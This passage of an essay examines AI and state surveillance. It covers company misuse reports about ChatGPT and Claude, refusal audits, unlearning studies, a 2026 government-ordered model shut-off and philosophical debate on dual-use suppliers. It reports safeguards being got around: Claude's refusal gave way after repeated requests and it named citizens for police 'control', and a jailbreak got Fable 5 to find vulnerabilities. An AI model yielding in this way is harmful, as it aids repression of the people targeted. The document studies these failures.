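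A hypothetical water company wants to respond to complaints sooner. It asks a model to write a program that collects public posts mentioning the company, then to sort the posts by subject and by how angry the writer seems, then to write code that matches the writers to customer accounts, and then to summarize each customer's history for the staff who will phone them. A police unit that wanted to stop a demonstration could make the same four requests, replacing the company's name with the name of a square and the customer accounts with an identity register. The purpose would show mainly in the data, which a careful user can withhold by asking only for the code.

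OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of the harmful activity the company finds falls in a "gray zone", where requests to translate a text or modify code could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

### What the companies have found

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts that probably belonged to users in China. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes how the users had ChatGPT write sales material for a social media monitoring tool, and how one of them used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. According to the sales material, the tool looked for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China and passed what it found to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.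 OpenAI could not verify these claims or see whether anyone had deployed the tool. The code was set up to analyse the posts with Meta's Llama 3.1, so ChatGPT helped to build the tool without running it.

According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), a user probably connected to a Chinese government body asked ChatGPT for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people it classed as high-risk. The user asked only for help with the proposal, and OpenAI does not know whether anyone built the system.

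By 2026 some security offices were using models for the monitoring itself. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes surveillance operations that the company disrupted between January and July. A municipal cyber police unit in China used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A state security bureau wrote its own manual for this kind of work. A Chinese office that collects intelligence on religious groups once employed many teams of analysts, and Anthropic says a single office with an AI assistant now produces thousands of investigations a month.

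In Iran, one unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Another built a browser extension that was disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times and collected the identities of social media users.

The largest system was in Mali, where one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a platform called Lakana 360. It was designed to let the state intelligence service monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. One component writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters, and the subscriber had its warrant requirement removed.

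Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, 2026). That fits the evidence from Xinjiang, where officials chose the targets. But where staffing limits surveillance, a government that needs far fewer officers than Xinjiang recruited could watch groups it would once have ignored.

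All these accounts come from the companies, and outsiders cannot check the logs behind them. They cover only the users the companies caught, and several attributions are tentative. Anthropic, for example, has only low confidence that a contractor for Chinese state security carried out one operation against Uyghurs in Syria. The companies also benefit from appearing vigilant, so their admissions of failure are the most credible part of the reports.

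### What the models refused

Claude's refusals mostly depended on the purpose that users stated. According to Anthropic, Claude refused explicit requests from the Iranian units for profiling and propaganda, but the company's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. In the Syrian operation, Claude declined to help with covert interrogation but drafted recruitment messages in the local dialect and translated the replies.

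Some refusals did not last. Claude refused when a user linked to a Chinese police academy asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest. After further requests, Claude gave the same user guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which included coercive questioning and close monitoring of their movements. In another case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

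Even when a user can't get around an AI model's refusal, the operation may go ahead. In October 2025, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT, though the posts that OpenAI found had attracted almost no attention.

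Models have occasionally helped with only the benign part of a request. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect posts by "key persons" on watchlists and send risk warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but offered no ideas for collecting it. The storage advice would have been equally useful to a hospital, and the users could have found it in a textbook.

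### What banning an account achieves

A ban is most effective when the monitoring runs on the company's model. The Chinese office that relied on an AI assistant for its investigations would have lost it as soon as Anthropic closed its accounts, and would have had to find another or rehire analysts. A company can also act early. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf, and found no evidence that anyone had yet used the platform's later stages against real targets.

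A ban does much less against someone who has used the model to write software. Lakana 360 ran on the Malian government's own machines with a different language model, so closing the consultant's account ended the design work but left the platform running. The users in OpenAI's 2025 case kept their debugged code. Both suppliers were in the same position as IBM after Landasoft learned to make its own version of i2.

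Banned users can also come back or go elsewhere. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and the users it caught there had got around the block with VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. Klein told Axios that some groups had switched to downloadable models after Anthropic's safeguards caused them too much trouble. That is some evidence that the safeguards hinder these groups, but nobody has measured how much work they lost by switching.

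Finding accounts that use a model for repression has the same statistical problem as flagging terrorists in a whole population. If 1,000 of a model's 100 million users are using it for repression, most of the customers flagged by even a very accurate detector will be innocent. Staff can review flagged accounts before the company bans anyone, and a mistaken ban harms a customer far less than a mistaken detention harms a suspect. But that review requires reading what customers typed. Microsoft had promised its cloud customers that it would not look at their files, whereas Anthropic requires customers of its newer Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety reviews. The commentator Masnick wrote in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) that this condition scared away some large companies.

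### Audits of refusal

Company reports describe only users who were caught, whereas an audit sends prepared requests to a model and records the answers. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), Hussain and Vincent, researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada, wrote 55 plain requests for help with surveillance in seven areas, including camera networks, tracking individuals, writing code and inferring private traits. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance in response to 33 of them, or 60 percent.

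The researchers used the public website between March and May 2026, without logging in, and sent each request once in a new session. Hussain judged by hand whether each answer gave real help. Two other AI models judged the same answers and agreed with Hussain 84.5 to 95.5 percent of the time. In most of the disagreements, Hussain was stricter.

ChatGPT helped with six of the seven requests about physical infrastructure and all four that combined several kinds of surveillance. It helped with only two of the seven that asked for automated monitoring of people such as activists, and four of the eleven about disinformation and censorship. Each group is so small that one different answer would change its percentage a lot. Still, the pattern matches what Anthropic found among real users, since ChatGPT was most likely to help when a request resembled ordinary engineering.

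The 60 percent figure is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain and Vincent wrote and adjusted their requests by trying them on ChatGPT, and they say the set is not representative. A representative set would be hard to build because there is no list of all possible surveillance requests to sample from. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because OpenAI's website does not show which version of the model answered.

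It is more difficult to judge which of the 33 answers were failures. One request asked for a system that recognises faces on 500 cameras at once, which an airport might legitimately want. Another asked for a hidden network of microphones in an apartment, for which a benign purpose is much harder to imagine. The audit counts both answers as compliance. It includes no matching innocent requests, so it cannot show how often a stricter model would turn away legitimate users such as airports and fraud investigators. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the content is available elsewhere, but they argue that the model gathers it and fits it to the user's situation, which would help a poorly equipped state more than a skilled engineer. They did not test this by comparing the model with an ordinary web search.

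Other tests treat ambiguous requests differently. SocialHarmBench, which Pandey and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, has 585 requests across 34 countries and seven political subjects, including surveillance. It excludes requests that could plausibly be benign, so a model that complies has clearly failed, but a good score doesn't show how a model handles ambiguous requests. The Dictatorship Eval, which Andrew Hall published in April 2026, tests models on authoritarian requests that range from openly stated to embedded in computer code. That range is closer to how the Iranian and Malian users worked.

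Automatic scoring can also make these tests unreliable. In four of the answers Hussain and Vincent collected, ChatGPT said it was refusing the request, then supplied code for a narrower version of it. The two scoring programs used for SocialHarmBench rated all four as largely harmless. A company that relied on these scores would have overestimated its safeguards.

### Removing a capability from a model

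A model trained to refuse harmful requests still has the knowledge to fulfil them, so researchers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge, mostly in biology and cybersecurity. One method, unlearning, continues training a finished model so that it loses its knowledge of a chosen subject and keeps the rest. Li and colleagues tested this in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). One model's score on questions about hazardous biology fell from 64 percent to 31 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58 percent to 57 percent. Most of the unintended loss was in related subjects, and the model became noticeably worse at virology and computer security, which doctors and network defenders need.

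The removal was also less complete than the scores suggested, because the method had mainly made the knowledge harder to reach. Łucki and colleagues found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that a very small amount of further training on unrelated material brought back most of the lost ability.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data works better than intervening after training. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts related to biological threats before training a fairly small model. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on the missing subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But it could still use the dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

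Capability removal may be a good way to keep a model from teaching someone to make a pathogen and still be nearly useless against the monitoring of dissidents. Facts about pathogens appear in particular documents that a filter can find and exclude, whereas sorting posts by subject or matching names across two lists relies on general abilities to read text and write code. A model that could not sort petitioners' posts could not sort complaints to a water company either. The police would also always supply the sensitive information themselves, because they hold the identity register.

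### Hosted and open-weight models

The supplier of a hosted model can read requests, add filters, close accounts and correct its mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company launched one model with a very broad biology filter and spent several weeks rewriting the rules to allow benign uses.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it privately. The maker can attach licence terms and train the model to refuse some requests, but cannot see what users ask or recall the copies. Users can also train their copy further, which is why the results on unlearning matter most for these models.

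The version of Llama named in the 2025 monitoring code has eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer. Deciding whether a post calls for a demonstration does not take a leading model. The Chinese law enforcement user whose campaign plan ChatGPT refused described operations that relied on locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, along with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Withdrawing every hosted American model would have left those operations mostly intact.

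Some benign uses of open-weight models also depend on the developer's lack of control. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and a journalist in an authoritarian country can use one without leaving a log. A developer that publishes its model's weights makes these uses possible but can no longer stop police from using the model for repression.

### The shut-off of June 2026

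The clearest test of how completely a supplier can withdraw a hosted model came in June 2026 and was prompted by fear of cyberattacks. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June the company received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government had not published the order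 when lawyers analysed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so its contents are known mainly from Anthropic.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. The government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, but the company did not say how long. Bove also reported that the Commerce Secretary had confirmed the change, in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

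Anthropic did not estimate how much the interruption harmed its users. It described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but the model had been out for only three days, so few people can have come to depend on it. Masnick was using it when it disappeared. Users could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, the previous public model, so most of them lost some time and had to use a weaker model. Foreign security teams that had just gained access to Mythos 5 probably lost more, since Anthropic said no other model was as good at finding software flaws.

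The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. A lasting drawback of the settlement is that the filter also stops a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to Opus 4.8.

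The shut-off worked within hours, faster than any recall of an installed program or a downloaded model could have. It was also crude, because the order distinguished between users by nationality and Anthropic had no record of their nationality. Microsoft could disable particular services for one Israeli unit because it knew which accounts belonged to that unit, and the American rule of November 2026 on remote computing likewise depends on data centres knowing their customers. To exclude the security services of one country, an AI company would need similar checks on every subscriber, and the consultant in Bamako might still have passed them as a private software developer.

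Security services were using older models. Every surveillance case in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which the June order left running.

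## Philosophical arguments about tools and their uses

Companies that supplied police forces and armies have mostly defended themselves by claiming that they sold standard products, that the buyers decided what to do with them, and that a competitor would have taken any order they refused. Philosophers have argued over all three claims, usually thinking of knives, bombs and viruses rather than police software.

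### Whether a tool can have values

According to the neutrality thesis, only people have values, not the objects they make and use. Many people say something like this when a tool does harm, but the philosopher Heyndels reviewed the debate, found few explicit defences of the thesis, and named Joseph Pitt's as the clear exception.

Pitt (2014) argues in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* that objects cannot hold values, because a value is an endorsement of some state of affairs that moves a person to act, and objects endorse nothing. He challenges anyone who disagrees to find the value in the object. A drawing of a bridge shows lengths and materials, but to learn why the bridge is so low, one has to ask about the people who built it. They may have wanted different things, so it is unclear whose values the bridge would contain.

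Link analysis fits this account well, since nobody can tell from a charting program's code whether the police are looking for a fraud ring or a prayer group. The police database from Urumqi fits it less well, because it had a search marker that grouped Uyghurs with terrorists and ex-convicts. An engineer who had never met the officials could infer from the marker what they thought of Uyghurs. Pitt could reply that the marker is only a few characters of code and that the prejudice belongs to whoever ordered it. Heyndels argues that a purely physical description of an artifact leaves out the function and intentions that make it an artifact. The marker's function is to treat Uyghurs as suspects, and a description that omits this does not explain what the marker is. Heyndels seems right about the marker, but the same reasoning gives no grounds for condemning the charting program.

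If only people have values, as the neutrality thesis holds, then people are responsible for a sale, including the person at the supplier who chose the customer. Under Pitt's argument, the hard drives that Seagate advertised for watching "key persons" are value-neutral, but the staff who wrote the advertisement are still responsible for it.

A tool can change what people do without having any values. The philosopher David Morrow argues, in John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology think tank, that technologies are not always neutral because they make some choices easier. A Chinese office that once needed many teams of analysts to investigate religious groups now needs an AI assistant, so it can investigate people it would previously have left alone. Someone who believes tools have no values can accept this argument, but then has to accept that the supplier made the extra surveillance more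 likely.

### Which kind of politics a central file has

The political theorist Langdon Winner argued against neutrality decades before Pitt defended it. His *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* defends the idea that technical systems "can embody specific forms of power and authority".

Some of Winner's examples are designs that favour one group over another. In the best known, the planner Robert Moses had the bridges over New York's parkways built too low for buses, so that poor and black New Yorkers, who seldom had cars, could not reach the beaches of Long Island. The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper later called this story an urban legend of their field, and buses did run to the main beach. The police app in Xinjiang is a better-documented example. At checkpoints it let officers choose between collecting information, holding the person and making an arrest. None of these options allowed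 someone to pass without a record, so a lenient officer had to work against the design.

Winner also discusses technologies that are political however people design them, and he separates a strong claim from a weak one. The strong claim is that some technologies require a particular political arrangement. For example, an atomic bomb is so dangerous that any country that has one must keep it under a strict chain of command. The weak claim is that a technology can be strongly compatible with an arrangement without requiring it, as advocates of solar power said of solar panels and democracy. Winner quotes one of them, Denis Hayes, who thought that wide use of nuclear power must push a society towards authoritarianism. Hayes was wrong about societies, since France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors and is still a democracy. His claim is closer to the truth for reactor sites,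 which need guards and strict procedures.

Neither claim applies to a charting program that a detective runs on the records of one case. But a platform that flags people across a whole population needs a file on everyone, and somebody must have the power to make banks, petrol stations and phone companies hand over their records. The strong claim is therefore true of how such a system works internally.

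A central file on residents does not make a government repressive, but it does make repression easier for any later government that wants it. Sweden and Denmark have for decades given every resident a number that links tax, health and address records, and they limit by law who may combine those records. Dutch municipal registers recorded religion before the Second World War for ordinary administrative reasons, and the German occupiers then used them to find Jews.

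Neutralists can correctly say that the Dutch registers stayed the same and only the users changed. But the registers would have been much less useful to the occupiers without a column for religion, which their designers could have left out. Leaving out religion would have protected fewer people in Xinjiang, where the police relied on such things as passport applications and phone use. A maker could do more by limiting the size of the file, for instance with a program that accepts only the records of a single case. This limit works only if the buyer cannot remove it, and the warrant requirement was taken out of Mali's phone surveillance platform, which a consultant had built.

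### The dual-use dilemma

Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, describe a well-meaning researcher who can foresee that someone else may misuse the work. Their main example is an Australian experiment reported in 2001. Scientists trying to make an infectious contraceptive to control Australia's periodic mouse plagues added one gene to a mild mousepox virus. The altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. The same textbook technique might produce a strain of smallpox that overcomes vaccination, which in hindsight was a good reason not to do the work, even though controlling mice was a good reason to do it.

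Miller and Selgelid distinguish the original users of research from secondary users, who use it for a purpose the researchers did not intend. IBM and Landasoft fit this distinction if Landasoft used what it had learned from i2 to build its own product. Sales of i2 itself to the Chinese police do not fit, because the police were the intended customers of IBM's resellers. A seller in that position faces the more ordinary decision of whether to do business with a particular customer.

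Suppliers can also choose their customers, whereas a scientist who publishes a result gives it to everyone. A software company can sell to a fraud squad in Leeds and refuse the police in Urumqi. Miller and Selgelid start from a presumption in favour of research, because knowledge and free inquiry are valuable in themselves. No similar presumption applies to a sale to a police bureau. Developers of open-weight AI models are closer to the mousepox scientists, since they release their work to honest and dishonest users at the same time.

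Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, writes that many scientists respond to the dual-use dilemma with what he calls scientific isolationism, the view that they may make scientific decisions without morally appraising the likely uses of the knowledge. Jensen Huang took a similar position when he told Congress that Nvidia would defer to the government on military uses of its chips. There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way, because governments have intelligence agencies and engineers are often bad at predicting what others will do with their inventions. But the division protects people only if the government does its part, and before October 2019 no American rule would have stopped a reseller from selling link analysis software to the Xinjiang police.

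#### Forge's criticism of the definition

John Forge (2009), a philosopher of science, wrote *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* because the term had no generally accepted definition. He warns that a definition based on the mere possibility of a bad use would cover more than any regulator could control, and he proposes looking at context. Australia regulates ammonium nitrate, an ordinary fertiliser, because people there might use it to make bombs. On a plane journey, scissors are dual-use only between the airport security gate and the baggage hall.

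Forge provisionally defines an item as dual-use if its main purpose is not making weapons, but there is a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it in an improvised one. He adds that this judgement depends on values, because people have to agree on which purposes are bad. Such agreement is difficult in Xinjiang, where the authorities describe the detentions as counter-terrorism.

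Police software is not a weapon, so Forge's definition does not cover it. *The limits of dual use*, an article on neuroscience, proposes a broader approach that fits such software better: looking for specific harmful uses in politics, security and intelligence as well as in the military. Forge's emphasis on context still applies. If "mass repression" replaces "a weapon" in his definition, the same program is dual-use when the buyer is the Xinjiang police in 2015 but not when the buyer is a British fraud squad. Regulators would then classify sales instead of products, as the US Entity List does. People could still dispute whether a risk is "high enough", and a seller who estimates the risk has a financial reason to put it low.

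### If we do not sell, someone else will

According to the replaceability argument, a seller's choice doesn't matter even if the product will do harm, because someone else would supply it anyway. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who wishes that nobody worked on chemical weapons but takes a job developing them because another scientist would otherwise take it. People used the same argument to defend British arms sales to South Africa. Glover observes that it would equally excuse a hired killer or a police torturer, since someone can always be found for those jobs. But he thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who, like him, judges acts mainly by their consequences.

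#### Shared harm

Suppliers sometimes also argue that their own contribution was too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 armed bandits who rob a village of 100 people. In the first week, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. In the second week, each takes a single bean from every villager's plate of 100 beans. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (Glover, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), though the villagers have again lost all their lunches. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one whole lunch.

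In Derek Parfit's later version, described in the New Statesman (2025), a thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims, and no victim can feel the difference made by any single press. Dozens of companies supplied chips, disks, databases and cameras to the Chinese police, and each can truthfully say that its part changed little. On Glover's reasoning, each company's share of the responsibility is small but not zero.

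#### Replaced harm

Replacement is a harder case because the harm would happen in full without the supplier, so the argument depends on facts about the substitute. Suppose a police force detains 100 people a month now and would detain 300 with a new program. If the only rival needs six months to produce an equally good one, refusing the sale prevents 1,200 detentions. If the seller thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the rival could deliver at once, the expected number of detentions prevented is still 300. Kagan (2011) applies the same reasoning, that a small chance of making a large difference still counts, to acts that seem to make no difference one at a time but do harm together.

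The argument that another supplier would sell the technology anyway fails when the buyer has no equal substitute or has to wait for one. Polaroid had almost no rival in instant film in 1971, although officials could still photograph people on ordinary film. The argument also fails when a supplier does more than sell. Dehomag designed punched cards for each customer's job and serviced the machines, and a rival would have needed time to learn the work.

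A supplier may have helped create its own substitute. Landasoft could replace i2 partly because it had spent years selling the program for IBM. A company that defends a sale by saying the buyer could turn to such a substitute is right, but its own earlier sales helped make the substitute available.

The argument is much stronger when equal products are already on the market, as with DNA kits in China today. Glover then considers the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down a job in weapons research can do useful work instead, may influence colleagues, and can criticise such research without looking like a hypocrite. He also describes "spirals", in which one person's choice makes the next person more likely to choose the same way. The Polaroid protest may have started one, since a wider campaign against American business in South Africa followed. Glover admits that such effects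 will sometimes be too small to decide the matter, especially for someone with little influence and a family to support, though a large technology company is seldom in that position.

Glover rejects the test of asking what would happen if every supplier sold to repressive police. A full description of the case includes the fact that other suppliers would step in, so the test gives the same answer as asking about one supplier's sale. But companies and governments can change that fact by agreeing on a common rule. A firm that sincerely blames its competitors has a reason to support export controls that bind them too. Technology companies and their trade associations have often lobbied against such controls, which weakens their use of the argument that others would step in. They can fairly reply that American rules do not bind Chinese competitors.

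#### Keeping one's hands clean

Some people would refuse the sale even if they were certain a competitor would make it. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that lies may come into the world but not through him. Glover suspects that people who follow it protect their own virtue even when other people suffer for it. In an example he discusses from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers will shoot 20 captives unless a traveller shoots one of them, so if the traveller refuses for the sake of a clean conscience, 19 people die whom he could have saved.

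This objection has less force against a company that declines to sell surveillance software, because refusing usually does the victims no harm. But if Gohdes's findings on Syria reflect cause and effect, an army with less information may kill more indiscriminately. A replacement supplier may also have fewer scruples. Microsoft's Israeli customer, for example, reportedly moved to companies that had agreed not to restrict it. A company that stays to restrain its customer can reasonably cite such cases, but only if it uses its influence.

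### Foreseeing abuse and advertising it

Philosophers have long distinguished between harm a person intends and harm they only foresee. A doctor who gives chemotherapy expects the patient's hair to fall out, but would be pleased if it did not. According to the doctrine of double effect, an act with a foreseen bad effect can be permissible if the act is not wrong in itself, the person neither wants the bad effect nor needs it to achieve the good one, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. The encyclopedia article *Double Effect and Dual Use* describes dual use as something intended for good effects that also has foreseeable bad ones.

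One way to distinguish intending abuse from foreseeing it is to ask whether the seller's plan would fail if the abuse never happened. Nvidia and Intel would have earned the same amount if the police in Urumqi had used their chips only to find stolen cars. By this test, the companies at most foresaw the abuse, and both say they did not know of it.

Cisco's 2008 presentation is different because it used the ability to identify Falun Gong material as a selling point. The company still did not need anyone to go to prison, and its defenders can fairly say that it only wanted a sale. That answers the charge that Cisco intended torture, but not the charge that its staff encouraged the repressive use. An advertiser who names a persecuted group does more than foresee what the buyer will do, because the advertisement may suggest a use the police had not considered. It also makes it very difficult for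 the company to claim later that nobody there had thought of that use. A single presentation may be the work of an overeager salesman, so the more important evidence is whether managers approved it and whether engineers then built what it promised.

Under the doctrine of double effect, a seller who foresees abuse without intending it still needs a good enough reason to sell. Selling servers throughout China helps hospitals and universities, which is a substantial reason to accept some misuse. A supplier to the Xinjiang police in 2017 could point only to the benefit of their ordinary detective work, which had to be weighed against mass detention. A supplier that avoids finding out who its customers are is also harder to excuse than one that tried and failed to foresee the abuse. This moral standard is stricter on sellers than American law, under which courts have sometimes required proof that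 the seller meant to assist the abuse.

In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge argues that engineers are responsible for the uses their tools make possible. He derives from this a duty not to provide the means to harm, which other considerations can sometimes outweigh. If engineers were responsible for every possible use, the inventor of the database would be responsible for how nearly every modern police state uses databases. The claim is more plausible if it covers only the uses a competent engineer would expect from the particular buyer, which is close to Forge's own emphasis on context.

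### The UN Guiding Principles

The United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They apply to companies of every size and set a standard beyond compliance with national law. Huang's answer that Nvidia would sell if the sale was legal therefore does not meet that standard. Under Principle 13, a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be directly linked to it through a business partner without contributing.

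The category determines what the company should do next. A company that causes a harm should stop. One that contributes to a harm should end its contribution and use its leverage (its ability to change the wrongdoer's conduct) to reduce any remaining harm. A company with only a link should use whatever leverage it has and try to gain more. If it cannot gain more, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing any harm that leaving might do to people. Ruggie (2016), who led the drafting of the principles, wrote that ending the relationship must be an option when abuse is severe and nothing improves in a reasonable time. Companies that cause or contribute to a harm should also help to remedy it. *Practical Meaning of Involvement* (2017), a draft paper by the law firm Debevoise and its partner Enodo, points out that this expectation does not apply to companies with only a link.

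The police or the army usually cause repression themselves, so suppliers mostly fall into the other two categories. The table gives a plausible classification of cases based on the evidence already described.

| Supplier | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Landasoft in Xinjiang | Contributing | It supplied software for flagging people and kept it running during the detentions |
| Cisco, if the plaintiffs' allegations are true | Contributing | Its engineers designed a system to track one religious group |
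| Cisco, on its own account | Linked at most | It sold the same equipment everywhere |
| IBM and i2 in Xinjiang | Linked, or contributing if it ignored signs of misuse | A reseller dealt with the police |
| Nvidia and Intel in Urumqi | Linked | Another company built the police computing centre with their chips |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Arguably contributing | Its engineers built a separate cloud area for the unit |

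The line between contributing to an abuse and being linked to it is the weak point, because companies initially classify themselves, and a company that calls itself linked is not expected to pay for a remedy. *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, a 2020 paper from B-Tech, a UN human rights project on technology companies, makes it harder for companies to classify themselves this way. It treats the maker of a product as a possible contributor to a customer's abuse of it, and it lists promotion and licensing, along with design and selling, among the activities a company has to check. A company that advertised its product for tracking a persecuted group would struggle to call itself merely linked.

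A company may also have lost its leverage by the time it learns of the abuse, as happened with copies of i2 already in police offices. The UN commentary recommends checking for risks early because contract terms can increase or reduce them.

The commentary also warns that a company can inherit human rights risks through an acquisition. Harris, which took over i2 in 2022, therefore has its own reason to find out which police forces its resellers supply.

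## Historical evidence on unmaking a technology

When a company refuses a customer or a government bans a sale, the technology still exists and someone else may supply it. If the technology were unmade, nobody could supply it to fraud squads or to detention camps. The usual objection is that a technology cannot be uninvented. Two sociologists at Edinburgh examined that objection in the case of the atomic bomb.

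### Whether people can forget how to build a bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented if designers stopped work and trained no successors. They start from a distinction, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, then store and copy it without meeting. Tacit knowledge, such as a machinist's feel for a metal, has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. It passes from person to person and decays without practice.

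Libraries would preserve bomb design indefinitely if it needed only explicit knowledge. If it also needs tacit knowledge, the drawings would survive a gap of perhaps two generations, but nobody alive would have the skill to work from them. A country that wanted a bomb would then have to reinvent much of it.

The full study, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories and on the history of several bomb programmes. During the war, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, saying that designing the bomb would be easy once the plutonium was available. The first staffing plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the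 physicists had expected to be trivial.

Later programmes knew what the Americans had done. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but its engineers still had to reinvent a good deal. Iraq bought equipment abroad from the 1970s onwards but could not recruit enough experienced people. By 1991 it had at least five designs and no bomb, and one inspector said he would not want to be around if the weapon the Iraqis had in mind "fell off the edge of this desk". Lack of skill was only part of the reason Iraq had no bomb, since an Israeli air raid in 1981 had destroyed its easier route to the nuclear material.

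The main objection is that relearning a skill is faster than learning it the first time, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede much of it. A country restarting a nuclear weapons programme would know that a bomb is possible, which the scientists of the 1940s did not. The nuclear power industry and mining, where engineers shape explosions, would have kept some of the skills alive. A group that wanted only a crude weapon might also need less skill than any national programme has used.

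Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a 1960s American experiment that supports the objection. A weapons laboratory chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about bombs, gave them only unclassified sources, and asked for a credible design. They produced one, but they did not have to build the bomb, and much of the tacit skill lies in building it.

Fogbank, the code name of a material in an American warhead, suggests that relearning can be slow even with good records. Production ended in 1989. When engineers tried to make it again in the 2000s, they succeeded only after years of work and tens of millions of dollars, and eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity nobody had thought important. The arms control specialist Christopher Ford, quoted in Foreign Policy in Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back*,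 calls it "terribly hard" to relearn such work after a long absence, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible.

Stopping practice probably delays nuclear weapons by years but does not abolish them. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit skill to friction, which slows a country down and gives other countries time to notice. They think disarmament would also require control of nuclear material and a change in what governments believe they need.

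### Whether the argument carries over to software

A program is fully explicit knowledge, since a computer can follow it without any judgement. A copy made in thirty years will be identical to the original. A police system could still decay without the people who connect new databases, correct the matching rules and repair faults. Landasoft's engineers were still fixing the Xinjiang software while the police were using it.

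Programming skills do decay. In April 2020 the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's old unemployment benefits system could not handle the number of pandemic claims. Few young programmers had learned the language. But the system had been running for about forty years, and a police force that could keep a tracking system running that long would hardly need the skill to write another.

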